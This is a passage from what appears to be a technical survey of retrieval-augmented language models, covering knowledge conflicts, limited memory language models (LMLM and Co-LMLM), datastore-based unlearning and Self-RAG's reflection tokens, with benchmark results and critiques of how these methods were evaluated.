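The second term falls as later tokens attend more to the marked statements, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. On the simplest part of ConFiQA, a benchmark of altered passages, exact match for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. But ConFiQA scores repeating the altered fact as correct. By the argument of Sun and colleagues, the same training could therefore do harm when the model should rely on knowledge stored in its weights over the passage.

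Real search results often contradict each other as well as the model, which makes the choice harder. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), human annotators read the top ten Google results for each query and labelled the kind of conflict. A model should give the newer answer if a page is outdated, but report both sides if the sources differ in opinion. Models are not good at reporting both sides. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when Sun and colleagues gave it two contradictory passages with plausible answers and expected it to report both.

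The same conflict can distort the scoring of these experiments, because researchers often use a language model as the judge. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the model under test repeated this advice as instructed. Its response matched the reference answer, which was only that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge that relies on its own weights instead of the reference answer will undercount the answers that followed a false passage.

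## Limited memory language models: keeping facts out of the weights

RETRO's training rewards the model for storing facts in its weights even when it has a datastore. Training a *limited memory language model* (LMLM) removes much of that reward. Before pretraining, an annotation model marks the facts in the training text and copies them into a datastore. During pretraining, the model sees each fact as a lookup result just before having to predict it, so memorizing the fact does little to improve its predictions.

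Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the method in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). The final version (2026) added several tests and changed "Large" to "Limited" in the title. In July 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers published a successor, Co-LMLM, which searches with a vector instead of a written query.

### One sentence from annotation to inference

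Each entry in an LMLM's datastore has an entity, a relation and a value. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" gives the entity "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value "August 15, 1769". The annotation model stores this entry and inserts a lookup into the sentence:

> Napoleon was born on (Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, first as the result of the lookup and then in the original text. Special tokens mark the parts of the lookup in the real training data. Only some of the text counts towards the loss:

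| Text | Who supplies it at inference | Counts in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | model | yes |
| Napoleon, Birth Date | model | yes |
| August 15, 1769 (lookup result) | datastore | no |
| August 15, 1769 (original text) | model | yes |

The second date still counts toward the loss, but the model can predict it by copying it from the lookup. Suppose an ordinary model gives "1769" a probability of 0.01. Its loss at that token is 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to store the year. A model that has just looked up the year may give it a probability of 0.99, so the loss is only 0.01 and training barely changes the weights.

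The entity and relation count fully toward the training loss, so the model learns to write queries. The token that opens a lookup also counts, so the model learns when to write them. At inference, the model might write "Napoleon was born on", open a lookup and write its query. A retriever embeds the query and returns the value of the closest entry, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". If no entry is similar enough, the retriever returns the word "unknown", which Zhao and colleagues didn't train the model to handle.

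A lookup is only useful if the model can predict the query from the text so far. GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages, but it had access to each whole passage and sometimes wrote queries that depended on later sentences. The team therefore trained a second model to predict the queries and discarded the 10% it predicted least accurately. They used the remaining examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, which then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting datastore has 54.6 million entries.

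### What the lookups add

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, and for each one an ordinary model of the same design on the same text without lookups. These are the results for the largest pair, with 382 million parameters, next to Meta's much larger Llama 2 7B:

| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 22.7 | 50.8 | 29.2 |

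FactScore splits a generated biography into single claims and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence, such as one giving a person's profession. The PopQA questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

The model had help deciding when to search. For FactScore, the team raised the probability of the tokens that make up a lookup, and for T-REx they forced a lookup at the missing word. The scores therefore show what the model can do with its datastore when it has this help, and are weaker evidence that it searches at the right time by itself.

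Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell from 7.7 to 6.3. The 6.3 figure covers only the original text and uses the model's own queries, but again at positions the annotation had fixed. With perfect lookups, perplexity would have been 5.2, so wrong queries and failed searches eliminated a good part of the possible gain.

Another experiment varied how many facts went into the datastore. The team first moved the facts for which a lookup most reduced the loss. A footballer's birth date would move early. The fact that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture would move late, because the district's name includes the prefecture's. For a 176-million-parameter model, FactScore was 10.1 with no facts moved, 26.1 with half moved and 30.6 with all moved. Moving the half that benefited most from lookups produced 78% of the gain.

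The method requires a lot of extra computation for models this small. Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as pretraining the ordinary 382-million-parameter model, although other models can reuse the annotations. Pretraining took 1.72 times as much computation because the lookups lengthen the text, and generating each token took 2.21 times as long.

### Co-LMLM: a hidden state as the query

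Many facts don't fit the form of entity, relation and value, and a written query can easily miss an entry that uses different words. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where "CO" stands for "continuous-query", requires neither that form nor written queries.

To look up a fact, Co-LMLM produces a single *fact token*. Its query is the *hidden state*, the vector that the network's last layer has already computed at that position. The retriever finds the stored vector closest to the query and inserts the attached text, and the model continues writing from there. After "Napoleon was born on", the hidden state can reflect everything in the document so far, while an LMLM's query contains only a name and a relation.

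To build the datastore, Feldman and colleagues ran the pretrained model over its annotated training corpus and saved its hidden state at every fact token, together with the words that state the fact. Wikipedia gave about 240 million entries, and adding 90 billion tokens of educational web pages brought the total to 2.2 billion.

For the search to work, hidden states that call for the same fact have to be similar. The annotation therefore pairs each fact with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and training uses a joint loss:

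$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss, excluding the positions $M$ of the inserted facts and their closing tokens. The fact token stays in the loss, so the model learns when to produce it. The second term is a *contrastive loss*, which teaches the model to match each fact to its own question among all the questions in the training batch. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.25.

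Let $f_i$ be the hidden state at fact $i$ and $q_i$ the hidden state at the end of its question, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $B$ facts, the contrastive loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f_i \cdot q_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_i \cdot q_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{q_i \cdot f_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{q_i \cdot f_k/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right question for a fact, and the second is the probability of choosing the right fact for a question. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which makes small differences in similarity count heavily. Suppose the hidden state before Napoleon's birth date has these similarities to three questions:

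| Question | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| When was Napoleon born? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Where was Napoleon born? | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| When was Mozart born? | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The loss in this direction is −ln 0.80, or about 0.23. Training lowers it by moving the hidden state towards the right question and away from the others. If two documents give Napoleon's birth date, training pulls both hidden states towards similar questions and so towards each other. This is presumably why the model can use a new sentence to retrieve a fact that another document states in different words.

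To test the value of this kind of query, the team trained a version that writes out a question and searches with a separate embedding model. This version scored 15.4% on TriviaQA's quiz questions, against 36.9% for Co-LMLM, and took 13 times as long to form a query. Part of the accuracy gap could come from the embedding model, which wasn't trained with the language model.

### Scores at 360 million parameters

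Feldman and colleagues trained ordinary models for comparison and rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotations. All the models in this table have 360 million parameters. The first three trained on Wikipedia, and the last trained mainly on web pages:

| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
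| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM's advantage is large on everything except T-REx, where its 1.1-point lead over the ordinary model is about the margin of error. The scores aren't comparable with those in the original LMLM paper, which used a different FactScore judge and rephrased the PopQA questions as sentences to complete.

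Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, is about the same as GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well models recall facts without searching, and Co-LMLM had a datastore of 240 million facts from Wikipedia. The comparison therefore shows how useful a datastore is to a tiny model, not that the model's weights hold more knowledge.

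The datastore of 2.2 billion entries gave Co-LMLM much lower perplexity on held-out web pages than the Wikipedia datastore did. With the larger datastore, Co-LMLM also had lower perplexity on these pages than SmolLM2, a public model of the same size trained on more than 40 times as much text. On Simple English Wikipedia articles, whose facts the Wikipedia datastore already covered, the extra entries raised perplexity slightly.

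Moving facts out of the weights had little effect on general language skills. On five tests of common sense and language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8% after training on Wikipedia. After training on web pages, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%.

### Comparison with ordinary retrieval

The LMLM papers also compare the method with ordinary retrieval, which places passages in the prompt. In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues labelled the model without passages "Standard", the name they used elsewhere for the ordinary model trained on the same text. Its scores, 15.2 on FactScore and 28.4 on T-REx, are in fact those of OpenAI's GPT-2. The final version corrects the label. With the matched ordinary model added, the results at 355 million parameters are:

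| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with four passages | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| Matched ordinary model | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The mislabelled row makes LMLM's gain on T-REx look like 30 points, but the gain over the matched model is 14. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, which is with the matched model when it has passages in its prompt.

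Feldman and colleagues ran that comparison for their models trained on web pages:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Ordinary retrieval did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and far better on T-REx, while Co-LMLM did better on PopQA and SimpleQA. The T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia, so a search for shared words can often find the exact sentence the model has to complete. Adding passages to the prompt also improved Co-LMLM's results on all four tests, most of all on T-REx. An operator who cares only about accuracy therefore has no strong reason to choose Co-LMLM over a prompt with passages. The distinctive advantage Co-LMLM is meant to offer is keeping facts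 out of the weights.

### With retrieval disabled

Both teams tested this promise by switching retrieval off. Co-LMLM's PopQA score fell from 46.5% to 13.5%, and Feldman and colleagues conclude that the method "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" out of the weights. The fall shows that the model relied on its datastore, but a model with all the same facts in its weights could show a similar fall if the datastore merely added more. To find out whether facts left the weights, we have to compare Co-LMLM without retrieval with an ordinary model that trained on the same text:

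| Test | Ordinary, Wikipedia | Co-LMLM off, Wikipedia | Ordinary, web pages | Co-LMLM off, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 50.5 | 33.3 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 16.2 |

T-REx gives the clearest evidence that the weights hold fewer facts. The ordinary model completes nearly half of these sentences from memory, and Co-LMLM scores about 19 points lower. The models trained on web pages show a similar drop on TriviaQA, where the ordinary model scores high enough for a drop to be visible. On PopQA and SimpleQA, the ordinary models score so low that even removing every fact from the weights would hardly change the results.

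FactScore gave the opposite result. Without retrieval, Co-LMLM's biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's at every size. One possible reason is that FactScore measures the share of claims that are true, so a biography that contains only vague, safe claims can score higher than one full of invented dates. The paper doesn't report the number or kind of claims in these biographies, so we can't check this.

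The original LMLM had similarly mixed results with its datastore off. It scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the ordinary model on T-REx at all four sizes, while its FactScore was higher at two sizes and lower at two.

This evidence suggests that limited memory training keeps only some facts out of the weights. RETRO with retrieval off predicted text about as well as an ordinary model, whereas limited memory models do clearly worse on facts that ordinary models memorize. But Co-LMLM still completed 27.4% of the T-REx sentences, so its weights still hold many facts, even if it could guess some of the answers from the wording.

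The team disabled retrieval by making it practically impossible for the model to produce a fact token, which may also exaggerate how many facts were kept out of the weights. In training, a fact token came before almost every fact, so the model learned to give that token a high probability after words like "was born on". With the token blocked, the model has to choose among continuations it was trained to avoid. A wrong answer could then mean either that the weights lack the fact or that the model has no practice in stating it without a lookup. Briefly fine-tuning both models to answer other questions closed-book would help separate these explanations.

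As further evidence, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts and tracked the loss on the lookup results. The loss fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high when they masked those tokens. We would expect this if the weights hadn't stored the facts. But masking also means the model was never trained to predict anything at those positions, so the loss could stay high there even if the model had learned some of the facts from the second copy in the text.

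### Unlearning by deleting entries

If a fact is only in the datastore, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. TOFU, a benchmark for *unlearning* (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model), has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The model is first trained on all of them and then has to forget 5%. Ideally, it then behaves as if it had never been trained on that 5%.

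*Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one that really didn't train on the deleted facts. A value below 0.05 means that the test can tell them apart. *Model utility* combines several measures of how well the model still answers other questions. Zhao and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
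| Nothing removed | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Never trained on the 5% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO, which retrains the weights | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| LMLM with entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |

LMLM passed the forgetting test with higher utility than NPO, the only other method in the team's comparison that passed. Deleting entries needed no further training and didn't lower LMLM's utility. Its utility started slightly below the ordinary model's, but the two scores aren't fully comparable because part of the utility score depends on probabilities that the team calculated differently for LMLM. The team's own 382-million-parameter LMLM also passed, with a forget quality of 0.70, as did Co-LMLM.

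TOFU is an easy case for deletion because no model can know its invented authors from pretraining, and the experimenters know exactly which entries to delete. A real person's birth date may be in dozens of documents. An operator would have to find every entry that states it, and a copy could still remain in the weights. In a sample of 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotation models missed 19 of 723 facts, and the language model trains on any missed fact in the ordinary way. The T-REx result with retrieval disabled also suggests that many real facts would survive deletion, because removing every relevant entry still leaves the model with what its weights can supply.

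Zhao and colleagues also tried altering entries instead of deleting them. They fine-tuned an LMLM to answer questions that need several lookups in a row, then changed facts in its datastore. On 1,000 new questions, it gave the answer that followed from the altered facts 69.6% of the time. The best earlier method in their comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 61.8%. The benchmark supplied the datastore, so this result doesn't include errors from automatic annotation.

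### Source links and what they guarantee

Each Co-LMLM entry links to the document it came from, so the system can show a source for every fact it looks up. These links are more precise than RETRO's log of neighbours because each one belongs to a few words that the model received. The model receives those words just before it writes the statement, so post-rationalization can't happen in its usual form.

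The link can still lead to the wrong source. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved "Bob Woodward" and gave that answer, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's novel. The model relied on the entry, whose source presumably names Woodward correctly as the author of another book called *Rage*. A reader who follows the link would have to notice that it concerns the wrong book.

A model can also write something other than what its lookup returned. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the original LMLM searched for the year he joined a club. The datastore returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". Later it searched for the manager who had made him a regular player, got "Japan national team" and wrote "Shinji Ono". The year and the manager's name weren't in the lookup results, so the model must have recalled or guessed them from its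 weights. A system that cited each lookup's source for the words after it would have credited these details to documents the model didn't get them from.

Such cases seem to be rare in Co-LMLM's short answers. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers to PopQA questions and found only one in which the model had retrieved the right fact but failed to state it. Neither team measured citation correctness or citation faithfulness directly.

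### Deciding when to look up

An LMLM learns when to search by imitating the annotation, which marks where a fact comes next. Of the 790 facts that Co-LMLM's annotation models marked in a sample of articles, about 11% either weren't real facts or repeated earlier ones, so the model also learned to search where it didn't need to.

To measure how much badly timed lookups hurt performance, Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer but still let the model write the query. For the model trained on web pages, this raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3% and the SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.6%. The largest gain was 9.3 points on T-REx, for a model with 135 million parameters. These models could have found many more answers if they had searched at the right time.

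On PopQA, though, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. The main problem on that test was retrieving the wrong text, which caused 32 of the 45 errors the team examined. Another 12 came from never searching for the fact in question. In one of those 12, the user asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, and the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. A forced lookup found the right name.

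Imitation can't correct this kind of mistake, because the loss rewards the model for searching where the annotations mark a search, whether or not the search helps answer a question. Zhao and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to teach the model to check results and try again, and search agents already learn to make search decisions this way.

### Limits of scale

The largest model either team pretrained has 382 million parameters. Larger models memorize more easily, so they might store a fact from the few mentions that the annotation missed. They also have more room for facts, so they benefit less from storing them elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether the gap on T-REx with retrieval disabled would persist in a model with billions of parameters. The tests also focus on short facts like those in Wikipedia, and it is less clear how to mark and store an explanation or an argument.

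Any training after pretraining also creates a problem for Co-LMLM. Its datastore holds the model's own hidden states, and fine-tuning changes how the model computes them, so old entries may no longer match new queries. An operator could recompute all 2.2 billion entries each time, but Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the datastore with less computation. REALM had the same problem on a smaller scale.

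## Self-RAG: learning to retrieve, cite and grade by imitation

A limited memory language model learns when to search by imitating annotations in its training text. Self-RAG learns this from labelled examples too, and also learns to judge whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the whole answer is. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) built it from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its scores are out of date, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and it is a good test of how much a model can learn about retrieval by copying another model's judgements.

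### Four kinds of reflection token

Self-RAG writes an answer one sentence at a time. Between sentences it can produce *reflection tokens*, special tokens that represent a decision or a grade. They are part of the model's vocabulary, and it predicts them the same way it predicts words.

| Kind of token | Based on | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | the question and the answer so far | yes, no, continue with the earlier passage |
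| Relevance | the question and a passage | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | the question, a passage and the new sentence | full, partial, none (or contradicted) |
| Usefulness | the question and the answer | 1 to 5 |

If asked when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened, the model might output "yes" to request a passage, mark the passage it receives "relevant", write "It opened in 1874", and grade the sentence as fully supported and the answer's usefulness as 5. The usefulness grade measures how helpful and informative the answer seems, regardless of whether it is true.

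### From GPT-4's labels to the training data

Paying people to label every sentence would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate the labels, with a separate prompt for each kind of token. For retrieval, GPT-4 had to judge whether finding documents on the web would help improve the response. They collected between about 3,800 and 19,300 labels of each kind and checked 20 of each by hand. Their judgments matched GPT-4's on 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.

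Self-RAG then trained a *critic*, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, to reproduce GPT-4's labels. The critic matched 93.8% of GPT-4's held-out labels for retrieval, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness.

The critic labelled 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and responses. About 92,000 came from general instruction data, and the rest from factual and scientific sources. These sources included ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, which contributed 3,897 examples and was later used to test citations.

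For each instruction-response pair, the critic first predicts whether retrieval would help. If it wouldn't, the pair gets only a "no" token and a usefulness grade. If it would, the retriever searches with both the instruction and the existing response, and the critic grades the retrieved passages. The team then inserts a passage before the response sentence, choosing one that is relevant and at least partly supports the sentence. If there is none, they insert a random passage and keep its unfavourable grade. In longer responses, the critic makes a new prediction before each sentence.

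The sentence in the finished example was written before the passage was attached, although the example looks as if someone had read the passage first. Post-rationalization follows the same order, but here the experimenters attach the passages, and they do it to create training data.

Finally, Asai and colleagues trained the *generator*, the model that answers users, on these examples. They masked the passages out of the loss, so it covers only the responses and the reflection tokens. As with the readers that Longpre and colleagues trained, training rewards the model for copying from useful passages and for relying on its weights when the passages are random. Like Atlas's training, this gives the model no reason to forget what it had already memorized.

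After training, the generator produces its own reflection tokens, so it no longer needs the critic. But the passages it receives are likely to be worse than those in training, because the retriever can search with only the question and the preceding sentence, whereas in training it could also use the response.

### How Self-RAG chooses a sentence

Before each sentence, the system compares the probabilities of the retrieval tokens for "yes" and "no". It retrieves if

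$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

The threshold $\delta$ was 0.2 in most tests. If "yes" has a probability of 0.10 and "no" has 0.30, the ratio is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25, so the system retrieves even though "no" is three times as likely. An operator can also set no threshold and let the model search only when it produces the "yes" token.

The model then reads each retrieved passage separately and writes one candidate sentence for each. The score of candidate $y_t$, written with passage $d$, is

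$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\, s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\, s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\, s_{\text{use}}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The three grades come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens, scaled so that each kind adds up to 1:

- $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant".
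- $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of full support plus half the probability of partial support.
- $s_{\text{use}}$ is an average in which the grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose passage A gives the lighthouse's opening date, and passage B describes the harbour and mentions the lighthouse without a date. The model writes "It opened in 1874" with A and "It opened in 1871" with B. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

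| | Candidate from A | Candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Support (full, partial, none) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, so 0.80 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, so 0.20 |
| Usefulness (5, 4, 3) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, so 0.75 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, so 0.75 |
| Score | 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.575 | 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.025 |

The system chooses the first sentence and cites A. If the operator set the support weight to 0, the second sentence would score higher, 1.825 to 1.775. In longer answers, the system keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and continues from both.

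Operators can change the weights without retraining, or discard every candidate the model grades as unsupported. On ASQA, a higher support weight improved citation precision but made answers less fluent. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support.

### Results against the baselines

All the models in this table had retrieved passages at test time. The citation scores use ALCE's metrics. ASQA correctness measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

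| Model | ASQA citation precision | ASQA citation recall | ASQA correctness | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same data | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 | 55.8 | 69.3 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 | 50.8 | 65.7 |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 baseline was trained on the same instructions and responses as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens. Self-RAG's citation scores are about 60 points higher, but its ASQA answers are no more correct. Much of the citation gap probably exists because the baseline was not trained to connect sentences to passages, while Self-RAG's procedure automatically assigns a source to each sentence it generates from a retrieved passage. The gains of 6.2 points on PopQA and 9.1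 on TriviaQA are better evidence that Self-RAG produces better answers.

Self-RAG also had some advantages in the comparison with ChatGPT. It had trained on ASQA examples, while ChatGPT was only instructed to cite its sources. Self-RAG also wrote several candidates for each sentence and chose among them partly by how well the retrieved passage supported them, which is close to what ALCE measures.

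Asai and colleagues tested which components mattered by training versions of the model on 50,000 examples and evaluating them on PopQA, health claims from PubHealth and 150 ASQA questions. Self-RAG clearly beat both a version trained without passages and one trained with the top passage but no reflection tokens. Using only the top-ranked passage at inference caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support grade from the score hurt results on ASQA. Part of Self-RAG's advantage therefore comes from generating several candidates and choosing among them.

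A small human study covered 50 samples from PopQA and a biography-writing test. Annotators often found the answers plausible and supported, more so on PopQA. They also mostly agreed with Self-RAG's relevance and support tokens. Their ratings of the answers excluded any that Self-RAG had marked as irrelevant or unsupported, so those ratings don't cover all of its output.

The published examples include an error that Self-RAG's grading missed and one that it caught. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris, citing a passage about Harris's essay *Lying*, and graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. In another example, it wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010, then marked the sentence as contradicted because, according to the passage, Tapner had stepped down in 2015.

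### What a Self-RAG citation shows

Self-RAG writes a candidate sentence with one newly retrieved passage in its context, and cites that passage. The cited passage could therefore have influenced the sentence, unlike passages that a system attaches to a closed-book answer. But the model can also draw on its weights and the earlier sentences of its answer.

Suppose the model's weights already hold the date 1874. The model may write "It opened in 1874" when given either passage. The scoring formula will favour the copy written with A, because A supports it, and the system will cite A. This citation is correct, but the model would have given the same date without A. Choosing among candidates this way can have the same result as post-rationalization, even though the model writes each sentence after reading its passage.

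The support token grades entailment, so it can't show whether a fact came from the passage or from the writer's memory. GPT-4 is prompted to judge only whether the passage supports the output, and the correct label is the same in both cases. In the training data, every sentence was written before the passage was retrieved.

The prompt given to GPT-4 also sets a loose standard for support. Its worked example gives the top grade to a sentence that lists text classification among the uses of word embeddings, although the passage doesn't mention text classification. This conflicts with the prompt's definition, which reserves the top grade for output almost identical to part of the passage.

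After a "continue" token, Self-RAG can also add claims that its passage doesn't support. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it first wrote a sentence that the passage fully supported. It then continued with the same passage and added that Bodrov was born in Moscow and is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage contains neither fact, so the model must have recalled or guessed them, and the published output has no support token for either claim.

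Asai and colleagues looked for signs that models relied on retrieved passages by taking the PopQA and TriviaQA questions each model answered correctly and checking whether the passages contained the answer. For Self-RAG, the answer was missing in only 2% of cases, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models. If Self-RAG had drawn on its weights as freely as those models, it should have answered more questions correctly when the passages didn't help. This is reasonable evidence that its training shifted reliance towards the passages, but establishing where a particular answer came from would require testing the model with altered passages, which they didn't do.

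A partial removal test would be easy to add. The system already processes each passage separately, so it could calculate how probable the chosen sentence would be given each of the other passages. If "It opened in 1874" is nearly as probable given the harbour passage as given A, the model relied little on A.

### Whether Self-RAG learned when to retrieve

The retrieval prompt for GPT-4 includes "What is the capital of France?" as a worked example, with "yes" as the answer to whether retrieval would help. The explanation given is that documents can still help even though the fact is widely known. The label therefore reflects GPT-4's assessment of whether documents would improve the response, not whether Llama 2 can answer without them, so two models with very different knowledge would get identical labels.

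Uncertainty played no part in Self-RAG's training labels, so the model could have learned to respond to it only by accident. Later descriptions sometimes miss this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes Self-RAG as calling the search tool when its draft answer is uncertain.

The citation results don't test the decision to retrieve either. Asai and colleagues set the retrieval threshold to 0 for ASQA because the task requires citations. Any ratio above 0 then triggers a search, so the system always retrieves.

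A direct test came in February 2024. Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, collected 1,271 questions that GPT-4 couldn't answer closed-book, about recent events, obscure subjects and invented personal diaries. They added 1,514 easy questions that even GPT-2 could answer. They then ran the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG with different thresholds:

| Threshold | Hard questions on which it retrieved | Hard questions answered correctly | Correct decisions on all 2,785 questions |
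|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 6.0% | 54.4% |
| None (the model decides) | 0.4% | 6.0% | 54.5% |

When Self-RAG made its own retrieval decisions, it almost never searched, even though every hard question required it. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem (last column). A system that never retrieved would make the right choice on every easy question and so score 54.4%, and no threshold beat that. Judging from the figures, at a threshold of 0.5 Self-RAG retrieved on about 21% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, so its decisions had almost nothing to do with whether retrieval was needed.

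Without retrieval, Self-RAG answered 88.2% of these easy questions correctly, compared with 89.8% for Llama 2's chat version, so training with passages hadn't erased such common facts from its weights.

With a retrieval threshold of 0.25, Self-RAG retrieved on every question, easy or hard, so it would also have done so at the lower threshold of 0.2 that Asai and colleagues used. The hard set includes 659 questions from PopQA and 295 from TriviaQA, two of the tests they used. Self-RAG therefore probably retrieved nearly every time on those tests, so its gains over the baselines must come from other parts of the method.

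All the questions in this test ask for facts, and GPT-4's labels would probably mark most of them as "yes". The test can't show whether Self-RAG separates factual questions from requests for a poem, which is closer to what it learned. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested several such distinctions separately, with 8,000 examples for each and equal numbers of "yes" and "no", so that guessing would score 50%:

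| The system has to tell whether | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | Separate classifiers, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the request needs factual knowledge | 72.8% | 64.9% | 90.4% |
| the answer changes over time | 47.5% | 54.4% | 86.7% |
| the model already knows the answer | 56.0% | 52.5% | 72.3% |

Self-RAG did best on the distinction its training labels cover and was close to guessing on the other two. The last column gives the results of small classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained on the hidden states of Llama 2's chat version. For the bottom row, they had the model answer each training question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. The classifier's 72.3% shows that the hidden states contain some information about which questions the model can answer, even before it answers. Self-RAG wasn't trained to use that information. The comparison isn't exact, because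 Self-RAG started from the base version of Llama 2, which may be able to answer a slightly different set of questions.

### Later comparisons

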